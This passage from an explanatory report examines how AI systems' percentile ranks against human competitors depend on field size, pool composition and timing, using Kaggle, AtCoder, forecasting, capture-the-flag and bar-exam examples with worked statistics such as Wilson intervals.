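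CoMind's final places could have been quite different. Teams that kept working after CoMind stopped could overtake it, and new teams could join. In the MABe contest, ten new teams with better scores would have moved CoMind from 3rd of 51 to 13th of 61 and lowered its percentile from 94.1 to 78.7. The switch to the private leaderboard could also have raised or lowered its rank.

CoMind also used code that other entrants had published. Human entrants can use that code too, so this is not an unfair advantage, but it means that CoMind's percentile may partly reflect other people's work. In the Impostor Hunt contest, which asked entrants to spot the fake text in each pair, CoMind reached a percentile of 97.5 but did not beat the best public notebook (a shared program that anyone can run). A person who submitted that notebook's predictions unchanged would have done at least as well. The five contests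 where CoMind improved on the best public notebook are better evidence of its own contribution.

### Optimisation programming on AtCoder

AtCoder is a Japanese website that runs programming contests. In its heuristic contests, all entrants write programs for the same optimisation problem, such as planning a factory's production, which is too hard to solve perfectly. The programs earn points for the quality of their solutions. As on Kaggle, the ranking during the contest is provisional. A private evaluation after the contest closes determines the final places, according to *ALE-Bench* (2025), which describes a set of AI tests made from these contests.

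ALE-Agent, built by the Tokyo company Sakana AI, won one of these contests on 14 December 2025, finishing ahead of 804 people in a four-hour event. Seven months earlier, it had come 21st among more than 1,000 people, a percentile of about 98, according to Sakana AI's *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems*.

A four-hour contest rewards fast trial and error as well as good ideas. ALE-Agent made 4,773 calls to two language models, which cost about $1,300 in total. Hiroomi Nochide, who wrote the problem, was impressed by the method the agent found. But he said that no human has the advantage of so many trials, and that he still thought people reasoned more accurately on one part of the problem.

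The rules that AtCoder (2025) issued in June let human entrants ask a chatbot for ideas and code, but did not let them use scripts to generate many solutions and keep the best. ALE-Agent, which worked this way, took part by special permission. Its win is good evidence of what an agent can produce in four hours with that budget, but it does not show how the agent would compare with people who could automate their own work. The win was also ALE-Agent's best result, and its rating across all its contests would have placed it 66th among active users.

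AI has since beaten a much stronger field. AtCoder's World Tour Finals brings together about a dozen of the world's best competitors. In July 2026 an OpenAI system beat all the human finalists in the heuristic contest, having come second the year before. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports that Przemysław Dębiak, the 2025 winner, guessed people would have needed at least a few more days to match its score. A percentile cannot show that margin, because a narrow win would also put the system at 100.

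### Forecasting tournaments

Metaculus runs tournaments in which people and AI systems (bots) estimate the probabilities of future events. A live entry is especially valuable here because the answers do not exist yet. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), Metaculus's review of its own and other research, warns that tests on past questions can leak information about what happened. It also reports how Metaculus's own bots placed in three seasons of its main public tournament, the Metaculus Cup, both among all entrants and among those who answered more than 75% of the questions.

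| Metaculus Cup | Place among all entrants | Percentile rank | Place among frequent forecasters | Percentile rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | 37th of 551 | 93.3 | 37th of 51 | 27.5 |
| Autumn 2025 | 23rd of 539 | 95.7 | 23rd of 42 | 45.2 |
| Spring 2026 | 33rd of 1,130 | 97.1 | 33rd of 54 | 38.9 |

The bot placed the same in both rankings each season, so everyone who finished ahead of it had answered more than 75% of the questions. In spring 2026, it finished ahead of all 1,076 entrants who answered fewer.

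Some of those people may have been better forecasters than the bot. Metaculus scores each forecast against the other forecasts on the same question and adds up the points, so a good forecaster who answers only ten questions has few chances to earn points. A bot can answer every question. The developer of one leading bot estimated that it had lost about 150 points by missing ten questions. Participation may not explain the whole drop from 97.1 to 38.9, though, because people who answer most of the questions are probably also more skilled than the rest.

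Comparing people and bots on the same questions removes the advantage of answering more questions. Metaculus did this every quarter from the third quarter of 2024 to the second quarter of 2025, and its team of professional forecasters outscored a team of the best bots each time. Specialised bots have placed higher in the Cup than Metaculus's own bots. One called Mantic came eighth of 549 in summer 2025, according to Guild of Scientific Troubadours' *Computers are beating humans at predicting future outcomes* (2025).

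### Security contests

In a capture-the-flag contest, teams earn points by solving computer-security puzzles and submitting the string of text, called a flag, hidden in each one. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) describes two such contests from March 2025 that admitted autonomous AI agents. Petrov and Volkov worked at Palisade Research, which organised the AI entries with the training company Hack The Box.

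The first contest had 20 challenges and lasted 48 hours. The best agent, CAI, solved 19 of them and came 20th. Its percentile was 95.0 among the 403 registered teams, but 87.3 among the 158 that solved at least one challenge. In the second contest, CAI solved 20 of 62 challenges and came 859th. Its percentile was 89.4 among the 8,129 registered teams and 78.5 among the 3,994 that solved at least one challenge.

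Speed decided many of the places in the first contest because the rules ranked faster teams higher when they had solved the same number of challenges. Four agents each solved 19 challenges but came 20th, 21st, 30th and 33rd, a spread of eight percentile points among the 158 active teams.

The timing of the ranking also mattered. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), which CAI's developers wrote, reports that the agent was sixth overall during the first three hours. They then paused it, and by the end of the contest it had dropped 14 places. Reporting only the early rank would have been accurate but flattering, and CoMind's Kaggle ranks could have the same problem.

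Neither contest compared one AI with one person. The second had 18,369 players, an average of 2.3 per registered team, and a team can divide the challenges among its members. The agents also had human help in advance, including about 500 hours that CAI's developers had spent on its harness. Palisade's entry, which used Anthropic's ready-made Claude Code, finished only one place behind CAI in the first contest. In the second, Palisade's entry came 2,496th, well behind CAI, because its harness could not interact with outside machines, as about two-thirds of the challenges required.

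The choice of challenges probably helped the agents in the first contest. Petrov and Volkov used only two types of challenge, both of which entrants could solve on their own computers. They set the difficulty so that one of their agents would solve about half the challenges. The best agents did far better than Petrov and Volkov expected.

### When the human entrants use AI

Suppose a person working without AI comes 100th of 1,000 in a contest, at the 90th percentile. The next year, 150 teams that would have finished lower start using AI agents and overtake them. The same performance now comes 250th, at the 75th percentile. If an unchanged AI system entered both contests, its percentile would fall in the same way.

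Include Security's *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026) describes a drop of this kind at the security contest BSidesSF. The author recalls coming fifth in 2025, competing alone, and estimates that they would have come about 75th in 2026 without AI. In a field of 500, that would be a fall from the 99th percentile to the 85th. The estimate is one person's guess, but 16 teams came close to solving everything in 2026, compared with one in 2025, and the author reports that the top ten had fully automated their work.

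*Skill or Shortcut* (Kearns, Jones and colleagues, 2026) examines six years of records from picoCTF, an educational security contest run by Carnegie Mellon University. In 2026, the top 50 of its 2,978 teams solved every challenge and tied on points, so speed alone determined their order. In each of the previous five years, first and fiftieth place were at least 1,000 points apart.

The records also show that returning players have become less likely to raise their percentiles. Of those who returned in 2022, before AI tools were widely available, 84% improved on their previous percentile, compared with 41% of those who returned after 2023. A stronger field would reduce this share even if the returning players were as good as their predecessors. Kearns and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole fall, and suggest that relying on AI may have kept some players from learning. The later group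 was also larger and probably less specialised. The records do not show who used AI, so they are not enough to separate these explanations.

Some organisers record which teams use AI agents. In a 2026 contest for company security teams, 54 teams registered an account for an AI agent, including 17 of the top 25 and 33 of the top 100, according to Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team*. Hack The Box cautions that this pattern does not prove that agents caused the better results. Strong teams may have been quicker to adopt them. Even so, readers can no longer treat a place near the top of that leaderboard as a purely human result.

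Kaggle's leaderboards now also include teams that use AI agents. In *How AI agents helped me win a Kaggle silver medal*, Lukyanenko describes coming 93rd of more than 6,000 teams. Agents wrote almost all of the code, but he decided what they should try. Coleman (2026) reports in *LLM Agents Help Win Kaggle Competition with 600K Lines of Code* that a team using three language models won a Playground contest in March 2026 after 850 experiments.

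If AI entries are separate and labelled, an evaluator can remove them to get a human-only ranking. The agent that came 33rd in Palisade's first contest was behind three other agents, so it ranked 30th against people alone. This doesn't work for a team like Lukyanenko's, where the person and the agents produced one result together. So anyone who replays a 2026 contest later will be comparing an AI with a mixture of people working alone and people using AI. People on an older leaderboard had less help from AI, but they also used older tools.

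### New rules in 2026

AtCoder's 2025 rules depended on distinguishing an AI assistant from an automated loop. By July 2026 some ordinary chat services were testing and improving their code repeatedly without being told to, according to AtCoder's *Planned Changes to the Generative AI Rules for AHC* (2026). From 29 August, AtCoder banned generative AI from its short heuristic contests, with exceptions for translation and approved code-completion tools. AtCoder's *Generative AI Rule Changes for Short AHCs* (2026) gives two main reasons for the ban, that entrants' own reasoning was coming to matter less and that those who could pay for more expensive AI plans might gain a large advantage.

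For its long contests, AtCoder plans a human-only division and a division that allows AI. Under the proposal in AtCoder's *Survey on Participation Divisions for Long-Term AHCs* (2026), both would appear on one standings page with each entrant's division marked, so an evaluator could calculate a percentile against the human-only entrants. But the proposal bars specialised agents such as ALE-Agent from both divisions, so researchers would need a special arrangement to enter such an agent. AtCoder has made such arrangements before, and its *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* (2026) lists OpenAI's entry as an exhibition match.

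Security contests have tried both separation and bans. UMassCTF (2026) offered the same challenges in two divisions with separate scoreboards. Its "Old Fashioned" division allowed chatbots as learning tools but banned autonomous agents. The organisers offered prizes only in the other division, to remove the incentive to cheat in this one. That may also have led some of the strongest teams to avoid the Old Fashioned division, which would make it easier for an AI to get a high percentile against the teams that remained.

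LakeCTF, a contest run from the Swiss university EPFL, banned generative AI. *The no-LLM policy* says the organisers will not enforce the ban, because players use their own computers and could secretly run a model on them. UMassCTF also relied on an honour system. At NorthSec, another 2026 contest, players reported their use of AI when they submitted a flag, but cryptax points out in *CTFs and AI* that they did not have to tell the truth. A percentile against a "human-only" pool in such contests is therefore reliable only if the entrants were honest.

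## How the number of human competitors changes the score

Suppose an agent is better than 90% of the people who enter Kaggle contests. It enters one contest against 50 of them and another against 1,000, and the two groups are equally skilled. On average, it will beat 90% of its opponents in either contest, so the size of the field does not by itself change the expected percentile. In the larger field, however, chance affects the percentile less, and first place is much harder to reach.

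The number of teams per contest varies widely in MLE-bench Lite. Ko and colleagues list it for 17 of the 22 contests. Among these, a contest on detecting insults had the fewest teams, with 50, and a contest on toxic comments had the most, with 4,539. Ten of the 17 had more than 1,000 teams.

### The value of one place

An AI's percentile among N human teams moves in steps of 100/N. Moving up one place adds 10 points among 10 people, 2 points among the 50 teams in the insults contest, 0.1 among 1,000 teams and about 0.02 in the toxic-comments contest. The same limit applies in medicine. *‘Pscore’*, a paper on comparing one person's MRI measurements with those of a control group, reports a smallest step of about 2 points with 48 controls and about 0.1 with 961.

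Decimal places can hide how coarse a percentile scale is. A percentile of 91.8 from a field of 50 people looks precise to a tenth of a point, but the next possible value is about two points away. A small field also leaves wider gaps between the human scores, so an agent can improve more without its percentile changing.

### Sampling error

If an agent beats 45 of the 50 teams in a contest, its percentile rank among those 50 has no sampling error. But readers often want to know how the agent compares with a wider population, such as everyone who enters contests of this kind. The 50 teams are a sample of that population, and a different 50 would probably have given a different percentile.

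Psychologists have the same problem when they compare a patient with a "normative sample", a group whose results serve as the standard. Humphris, Crawford and colleagues (2013), in *UK population norms for the modified dental anxiety scale with percentile calculator*, point out that a clinician wants to know where a patient stands in the population, not just in the sample. They argue that the sample percentile should come with an interval because it is only an estimate of the population percentile.

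Oosterhuis, van der Ark and Sijtsma (2017) say in *Standard Errors and Confidence Intervals of Norm Statistics* that test developers often leave the interval out. They give the example of a five-year-old boy who scores 56 on a test of social skills. The manual treats any score below the 5th percentile, which was 59 in the normative sample, as a significant deficit. He appears to have a significant deficit, even after allowing for error in his own score. Once Oosterhuis and colleagues also allow for sampling error in the 59, they can no longer tell whether his deficit is significant or only moderate.

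If N human entrants are drawn at random from a population, and the agent is better than a share P of that population, it beats each entrant with probability P. The number of entrants it beats has a variance of NP(1 − P), so the share it beats has a standard error of √(P(1 − P)/N). Halving this error therefore takes four times as many entrants. For P = 0.9, the standard error is 9.5 percentage points with 10 entrants, 3.0 with 100 and 0.95 with 1,000.

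The standard error is largest in the middle of the scale. With 50 entrants, it is 7.1 points at the 50th percentile, 4.2 at the 90th and 1.4 at the 99th. Excellent agents are still hard to separate in a small field, because 1.4 points is more than the whole distance from 99 to 100. The raw score needed to reach a very high percentile is also uncertain, since in a field of 50 it depends on the best one or two people.

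None of this includes variation in the agent's own results. In their main experiment, Ko and colleagues report an average percentile of 45.4 for their baseline agent, with a standard error of 4.8. That error reflects variation across repeated runs, all scored against the same human leaderboards. More runs would make the average more precise but would add no information about the human population.

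### Computing an interval

The textbook method uses the observed share plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which is meant to give a 95% confidence interval. It works badly for small fields and high percentiles. An agent that beat 9 of 10 people would get an interval from 71.4 to 108.6, and one that beat all 10 would get an interval of zero width at 100, as if there were no uncertainty.

Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, showed that this method is unreliable far more often than people had realised, and that the usual textbook advice on when it is safe "cannot be trusted". One of the two methods they recommend for small samples is the Wilson interval. If p is the share of the N human entrants that the agent beat, and z is 1.96, the interval is the centre plus or minus the half-width:

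centre = (p + z²/2N) / (1 + z²/N)

half-width = z × √(p(1 − p)/N + z²/4N²) / (1 + z²/N)

An agent that beat 45 of 50 teams has p = 0.9. The interval's centre is 0.871 and its half-width is 0.085, so it runs from 78.6 to 95.7 on the percentile scale. It extends further below 90 than above it, and it cannot exceed 100.

| Human entrants | Number beaten | Percentile | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
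| 10 | 9 | 90.0 | 59.6 to 98.2 |
| 50 | 45 | 90.0 | 78.6 to 95.7 |
| 100 | 90 | 90.0 | 82.6 to 94.5 |
| 1,000 | 900 | 90.0 | 88.0 to 91.7 |
| 4,539 | 4,085 | 90.0 | 89.1 to 90.8 |

The percentile is 90 in every row, but the agent in the first row could easily be little better than the typical entrant. AIDE's bike-rental result comes from a field of 3,243 teams, so its interval is only 91.0 to 92.8.

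Ties widen the interval. Humphris and colleagues use a method that accounts for them, illustrated with a sample of 100 people. If 89 people scored lower than a patient and 2 scored the same, the percentile is 90 and the interval is 82.2 to 95.3, close to the Wilson interval for 90 out of 100. If 85 scored lower and 10 tied, the percentile is still 90, but the interval grows to 79.8 to 97.1, because a finer test might have put the patient above or below all ten. Crawford's *Proposed reporting standards for percentile norms in neuropsychology* offers a free program for this calculation. It needs only the number of people who scored lower, the number who tied and the sample size, all of which an evaluator can count on a leaderboard.

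A percentile should therefore come with the number of human competitors and an interval, as in "beat 45 of 50 human teams (90%, 95% interval 79 to 96)". Readers can then redo the calculation with another method, and can see that a 90 from a field of 50 is less precise than a 90 from a field of 4,539.

### First place in small and large fields

The number of competitors matters most for claims that an AI beat everyone. An agent that is better than 99% of the population beats one random entrant with probability 0.99. It beats all of 50 random entrants with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61. With 1,000 random entrants, the probability falls to 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000.

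| Agent is better than | Chance of beating all 10 | All 50 | All 1,000 | All 4,539 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of the population | 35% | 0.5% | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 0.004% | Almost 0 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 37% | 1.1% |

A larger contest is harder to win because it is more likely to include someone exceptional. If skill followed a normal (bell-shaped) curve, the best of 50 random people would be about 2.2 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2.

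The calculation can also be reversed to find how much a win proves. An agent that is better than 94.2% of the population has a 5% chance of beating 50 random entrants, so a win over 50 people is reasonable evidence that an agent is better than about 94% of such people, but not that it is better than 99%. A win over 1,000 people raises this lower limit to 99.7%. For a win over N people, where N is more than about 30, a good approximation of the limit is (100 − 300/N)%. ALE-Agent beat 804 people in the AtCoder contest it won, which would put its limit at about 99.6% if those people were a random draw.

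In the insults contest, one of the six versions of the agent that Ko and colleagues compared had an average percentile of 100, so it beat all 50 teams in each of its three runs. These don't count as 150 separate wins because the opponents were the same 50 teams each time. The result still shows only that this version would beat at least about 94% of the human population.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes giving people and AI systems the same tests of ten mental abilities, such as memory and reasoning, and reporting the percentage of the human sample that each system outperforms. Its example of a system that can match almost anyone in the sample is one that scores at the 99th percentile on all ten. Burnell and colleagues also consider requiring a score at or above the best human's, but note that the uncertainty around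 a maximum is hard to quantify. The 99th percentile is a better choice only if the sample is large, because among 50 people a system has to beat every one of them to score above the 98th percentile.

Places from fields of different sizes are not comparable for the same reason. CoMind placed third among 51 teams in one contest, ahead of 48 of its 50 opponents, for an interval of 86.5 to 98.9. It placed fourth among 1,966 in another, ahead of 1,962 of 1,965, for an interval of 99.6 to 99.9. If the two fields were equally skilled, the fourth place would be the stronger result. Kaggle's medal cut-offs partly allow for field size because they depend on the number of teams.

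### Why real entrants are not a random draw

Every interval above assumes that the human entrants are independent random draws from some population. Burnell and colleagues' plan to recruit a demographically representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education would come close to meeting this assumption. Kaggle's entrants do not meet it, because they choose their own contests and learn from one another.

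Teams that submit the same public notebook get the same score, so together they provide about as much information as one team. Suppose 1,000 teams form 100 groups of ten, and every team in a group submits the same notebook. The agent then beats either all ten teams in a group or none of them. The standard error at the 90th percentile is 3.0 points, the same as for 100 independent teams, whereas it would be 0.95 points for 1,000 independent teams.

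The same people also enter many contests. Chan and colleagues found nine people who had each won medals in more than 75 contests. Two leaderboards can therefore share many of their strongest entrants, and an evaluator who treats the leaderboards as separate samples will overstate how many different people the agent has competed against.

Copying makes the usual interval too narrow, but the interval can also be too wide. If almost everyone in the population of interest entered the contest, hardly anyone is left to sample, so the sampling error is close to zero. That might be true of a small specialist field, but it is unlikely if the population is all working data scientists.

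### A large pool can still be biased

Adding more people of the same kind reduces sampling error but doesn't reduce bias in who enters. The same is true of surveys. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys with official figures on how many American adults had received a first dose of a Covid-19 vaccine. By May 2021, a survey of Facebook users with about 250,000 responses a week was 17 percentage points too high, and a Census Bureau survey with about 75,000 responses was 14 points too high. A much smaller survey, with about 1,000 carefully recruited respondents, was off by about 4 points.

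At one point, the Facebook survey was no more accurate than a simple random sample of 10 people. Bradley and colleagues explain this with an exact formula. The error equals the correlation between being in the sample and giving a particular answer, multiplied by √((M − n)/n) and by the standard deviation of the answers, where n is the sample size and M is the population size. With 250,000 respondents out of roughly 250 million adults, the square root is about 32. A correlation of only 0.01 then produces an error of about 16 points.

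The same thing can happen on a leaderboard. Suppose an agent is better than 80% of working data scientists, but a contest attracts so many beginners that the agent beats 90% of the entrants. With 50 entrants, the interval is 78.6 to 95.7, which includes the true figure of 80, but with 4,539 entrants it narrows to 89.1 to 90.8 and no longer does. The bias is 10 points in both cases, but it equals about 2.4 standard errors in the small field and 22 in the large one. A reader who relied on the interval would be more confident of the wrong answer in the larger contest.

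*The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026), a study of polling for the 2024 US presidential election, derives the same pattern. If the bias in who responds stays fixed, the error measured in standard errors grows with the square root of the sample size, which statisticians call the Big Data Paradox.

An interval therefore needs a description of the people it is based on. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, asks developers to state the number of people in a human comparison, their qualifications and how the evaluators recruited them. It also asks for a confidence interval or standard error. The leaderboard of an old Kaggle contest shows the number of teams, but finding out how skilled they were takes more work.

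## How the skill of the human competitors changes the score

### GPT-4's bar exam score

When OpenAI released its language model GPT-4 in March 2023, it announced that the model had passed a simulated bar exam, the licensing test for American lawyers, with a score around the top 10% of test takers. The legal press repeated the figure, including ABA Journal in *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile*. GPT-4 passed by a wide margin, but whether it beat 90% of test takers depends on which test takers it is compared with.

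*GPT-4 passes the bar exam* (Katz, Bommarito and colleagues, 2024) describes the Uniform Bar Exam, which takes 12 hours over two days. Half of its 400 points come from 200 multiple-choice questions, and the other half from essays and practical writing tasks. Most of the states that use it set a pass mark between 260 and 270. GPT-4 scored 297 in the paper's test, or 298 by OpenAI's count.

The percentile had a much weaker basis than the score. The organisation that writes the exam publishes no percentiles for it, and OpenAI gave no source for its figure. A draft by Katz and colleagues mentioned the 90th percentile only in a footnote, which relied on a chart from "a recent exam administration". According to Reuters' *Stellar or so-so?* (2023), that chart came from Illinois's February 2019 exam.

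Ranking high on the bar exam is easier in February than in July, because most February takers have already failed in July. In Illinois in 2021, 426 of the 710 February takers were repeating the exam. On the Illinois charts, the median score was about 264 in February and 282 in July. *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (Martínez, 2024) reports these figures and compares GPT-4's score with those of three stronger groups of test takers.

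| Reference pool | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays and practical tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| February takers, Illinois | 90 | 95 | 69 |
| July takers, Illinois | 68 | 86 | 48 |
| First-time takers | 62 | 79 | 42 |
| First-time takers who passed | 45 | 69 | 15 |

GPT-4's answers and score are the same in every row, but its percentile falls from 90 to 45 because the people it is compared with change. (Martínez's abstract gives 48 instead of 45, his figure for a score of 300.) On the essays, which he considers closer to lawyers' daily work, GPT-4 drops from well above the middle of the February pool to near the bottom of those who passed.

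The figures in the lower rows are estimates. The July figures come from a 2018 chart, when the Illinois exam was similar to the Uniform Bar Exam but not identical. Martínez had no chart for first-time takers, so he assumed that their scores followed a normal curve with an average of 287.6, twice the published average for the multiple-choice half. He worked out the curve's spread from New York's pass rate. To estimate the scores of people who passed, he removed all scores below 270.

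A different pass rate would change his results. Katz and colleagues write that roughly one in five people fail the exam at their first attempt. If that were the failure rate at New York's pass mark of 266, the same method would put GPT-4 at about the 66th percentile of first-time takers and the 54th percentile of those who passed. His estimate of the 45th percentile among those who passed could therefore easily be about ten points too low. But no plausible pass rate would put GPT-4 at the 90th percentile of first-time takers. For a score of 298 to beat 90% of them with that average, the scores would have to be so close together that only about one person in 250 failed.

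Katz and Bommarito told Reuters that they stood by the 90th percentile. They called it conservative because they had discarded GPT-4's high essay scores and used results from before the Covid-19 pandemic, which they thought had set back law students' learning. Neither reason justifies comparing GPT-4 with the February takers. Discarding high essay scores affects GPT-4's score, not the comparison group, and Martínez's July chart also predates the pandemic. Katz and Bommarito also promised to correct "points of confusion" in the final version of their paper, whose main text gives the score of 297 and no overall percentile.

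Martínez also questioned the score itself. He repeated the multiple-choice part and got almost the same accuracy, 75.6% against 75.7%. He was less sure of the essay scores, because two of the original researchers had graded the essays by comparing them with good answers published by state bars. They had no official marking guide and had not trained as bar exam graders. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that they could not reproduce the official process, but they think an error large enough to change their conclusions is unlikely. Martínez estimates that if official graders would have given the essays 9 points less, GPT-4's essays would be at the 24th percentile of first-time takers instead of the 42nd. Such an error would lower every row of the table, but the differences between the rows come from the choice of pool.

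The choice of pool matters most for middling scores. A score of 270 is at the 58th percentile among February takers but at the 0th among those who passed. An AI that beats almost everyone will rank high in any of these pools. For example, a score of 350 is above the 99th percentile in February and at the 94th among those who passed.

### Casual entrants

GPT-4's percentile falls from 62 among all first-time takers to 45 among those who scored at least 270 because the second group excludes low scorers, all of whom GPT-4 beat. On Martínez's curve, 31% of first-time takers scored below 270. GPT-4 also beat 45% of the other 69%, which is another 31% of all first-time takers, for a total of 62%.

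The same thing happens when casual entrants join a contest. Suppose that they make up a share c of the pool, that the AI beats all of them, and that it beats a share P of the serious entrants. Its percentile in the whole pool, written as a share, is then

c + (1 − c)P

Suppose 40 of 100 teams spent an afternoon on a contest and gave up, while the other 60 worked on it for weeks. An agent that beats 60% of the serious teams beats 36 of them. It also beats the 40 casual teams, so its percentile is 76.

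Casual entrants raise a weak agent's percentile more than a strong one's. With the same 40 casual teams, an agent that beats none of the 60 serious teams gets a percentile of 40, one that beats 20% of them gets 52, and one that beats 95% gets 97. This is a particular problem for claims that an AI is better than the median human competitor, because an agent at the median of this leaderboard has beaten only 10 of the serious teams.

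Casual entrants also narrow the gaps between agents' percentiles. Two agents that beat 60% and 80% of the serious teams get percentiles of 76 and 88, so a gap of 20 points shrinks to 12. Removing weak competitors widens the gaps again. Martínez raised GPT-4's multiple-choice score from about 150 to 164 with a more detailed prompt that included worked examples. This raised its percentile by 23 points among first-time takers and by 34 among those who passed.

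An evaluator who knew c, the casual share of the pool, could reverse the formula to recover P, the share of serious entrants the agent beat. But leaderboards don't show which entrants are casual, and the result depends heavily on c. An agent with a percentile of 76 has beaten 70% of the serious entrants if a fifth of the pool is casual, 60% if two-fifths are, and 40% if three-fifths are.

The formula also assumes that casual entrants are easy to beat, which is not always true on Kaggle. Someone who spends ten minutes on a contest can upload the predictions of a strong public notebook and finish above people who worked for weeks. If the agent beats only a share b of the casual entrants, its percentile is cb + (1 − c)P. With c = 0.4, b = 0.3 and P = 0.6, the casual entrants lower the agent's percentile from 60 to 48 instead of raising it.

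### Who is on a Kaggle leaderboard

Tan and colleagues give a similar warning about their own results. They write that the teams on a Kaggle leaderboard include serious competitors, casual ones and people whose entries came partly from automated tools, and that the mixture varies from contest to contest. Although their measure is called "Exceeds % of Human", they advise reading it as a position on an old leaderboard, not as a measurement of human ability.

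Their experiments also help show how strong the competitors in each contest were. They ran AutoGluon, a free program that trains and combines standard prediction models without using a language model, on the same 16 contests. It finished above the median in 12 of them and had an average percentile of 57.9. A person could get these results today with very little knowledge of the problem, so finishing above the median in these contests is weak evidence of expertise.

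The comparison is most useful for a single contest. In a contest on predicting house prices, Tan and colleagues' system, AgentGA, had a percentile of 96.5, but AutoGluon, a standard program, had 97.0. In the bike-rental contest, AgentGA had 93.3 and AutoGluon only 9.1, so AgentGA must have done something there that AutoGluon did not. AgentGA's two percentiles are almost the same, but the bike-rental result is much better evidence of skill.

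A high percentile for AutoGluon may mean that the field was full of casual entrants, or that AutoGluon beat serious competitors who had poorer tools, since Tan and colleagues used a version newer than any of the contests. Either way, the percentile shows how hard that field is to beat with today's standard methods.

### Pools that include only the best

Some evaluators do the opposite and keep only the top of the leaderboard. If the pool contains the best k of M people, and an agent has a percentile of P (again as a share) among all M, its percentile in the smaller pool is

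1 − (M/k)(1 − P)

or zero if that comes out negative. An agent that fewer than k people beat keeps a percentile above zero, but each person ahead of it now costs M/k times as much. Every other agent gets zero. The table shows the effect of keeping the top 10 of 200 people.

| People ahead of the agent | Percentile among all 200 | Percentile among the top 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 99.5 | 90 |
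| 5 | 97.5 | 50 |
| 10 | 95 | 0 |
| 100 | 50 | 0 |

Kenia and colleagues used a pool of this kind for ReX-MLE, their medical-imaging benchmark. For each of its 20 challenges, they took the ten best human scores from the public test leaderboard, or all they could find if there were fewer than ten. The original challenges had typically attracted more than 200 registrants or a large number of submissions. In 2025, the researchers tested three agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5, giving them 24 hours for each challenge. The agents' average percentiles were 4.5 for ML-Master, 9.1 for AIDE and 12.2 for R&D-Agent.

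These figures are not comparable with the percentiles near 90 that researchers reported on MLE-bench Lite in 2026, because the tasks and models are different and the MLE-bench pools include everyone on the leaderboard.

In ReX-MLE, an agent at the 0th percentile did worse than every human in the pool on every metric. An agent that would have come 11th out of 200 could get the same score as one that submitted blank images. Of the 60 runs, 32 had a percentile of 0 and another 3 failed and also counted as zero, so more than half of the results don't show how far the agent was from the tenth-best human.

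Most of the runs at the 0th percentile had raw scores so low that they would rank low in any reasonable pool of competitors. In 27 of these 32 runs, the agent's main score was less than a quarter of the winner's. Many of the challenges use the Dice score, which measures the overlap between the areas an agent and an expert marked on a scan, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. In the challenge on finding stroke damage, the three agents scored 0.00, 0.02 and 0.04, and the winner scored 0.79. The same agents also did badly in some of MLE-bench's medical contests. In one of them, the best agent had a Dice score of 0.133, compared with 0.948 for the human result that Kenia and colleagues used as their standard.

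A few of the zeros are near misses. In a challenge on rating the quality of CT scans, ML-Master scored 2.50 and the winner 2.74, but ML-Master's percentile was 0. R&D-Agent scored 2.66 in the same challenge and reached the 50th percentile. When the researchers gave it three days instead of one, it scored 2.70 and reached the 83rd. Two other runs scored 2.62, to two decimal places, but their percentiles were 17 and 33. Because the pool is so small and everyone in it is good, a tiny difference in score can change an agent's percentile by a large amount.

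Percentiles above zero also need to be checked against the underlying scores. In a challenge on outlining tumours in MRI scans, R&D-Agent had a percentile of 58 with a Dice score of 0.28, while the winner's Dice score was 0.53. In a challenge on outlining blood vessels in the brain, its Dice score was 0.73, against the winner's 0.88, but its percentile was only 3. An agent can even have a higher Dice score than another but a lower percentile in the same challenge. In another challenge on brain vessels, AIDE had a Dice score of 0.01 and a percentile of 10, while R&D-Agent had a Dice score of 0.50 and a percentile of 0. The percentile also depends on other metrics, so AIDE probably beat someone on one of those, but its higher percentile doesn't mean its work was more useful to a doctor.

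### Old leaderboards

The age of a leaderboard also affects how strong its competitors look. Audran-Reiss and colleagues found that their agents did far better in old contests than in those after 2022, and they point out that old human scores may not represent current standards in machine learning. Suppose an agent beats all 50 teams in the old insult-detection contest, but 15 of them would beat it if they could enter again with a modern language model. If they did, the agent's percentile would fall from 100 to 70 with the same predictions.

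If old leaderboards were always easier, an agent's percentile should fall steadily from older contests to newer ones. Tan and colleagues' 2026 results allow a rough test because they cover 16 contests from the 2010s to 2023. The table averages the percentiles by contest start date.

| Contests | Number | AgentGA | AutoGluon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2020 | 5 | 81.4 | 59.3 |
| 2021 and 2022 | 5 | 56.8 | 44.9 |
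| 2023 | 6 | 74.5 | 67.6 |

Percentile ranks do not fall steadily from older contests to newer ones. AgentGA ranked lowest in the middle period, and AutoGluon ranked highest in the newest contests. The low averages for 2021 and 2022 may be due more to the data than to the skill of the competitors. In one of those contests, the test data came from a later period than the training data. In another, half of the rows that AgentGA held back to check its work had exact copies among the rows it trained on. Tan and colleagues suggest that these problems may have misled the agent about how good its models were.

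These results are compatible with those of Audran-Reiss and colleagues, because all 16 contests involve tables of data, while MLE-bench also includes images and text. Pretrained models for images and text have changed far more since the older contests closed. The table also covers few contests, and those from 2021 onwards belong to Kaggle's simpler playground series. But agents can rank high against people who have recent tools. CoMind averaged above the 90th percentile in the live contests it entered in 2025, although those rankings were probably provisional.

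A newer pool can also be weaker than an older one. Katz and Bommarito suggested this about the bar exam, arguing that law students had learned less during the pandemic. On Kaggle, a popular contest may attract more beginners each year, while other entrants become stronger by using AI agents. The date of a leaderboard is therefore worth reporting, but it is not enough to show whether the competitors were easy to beat.

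### Choosing and describing the pool

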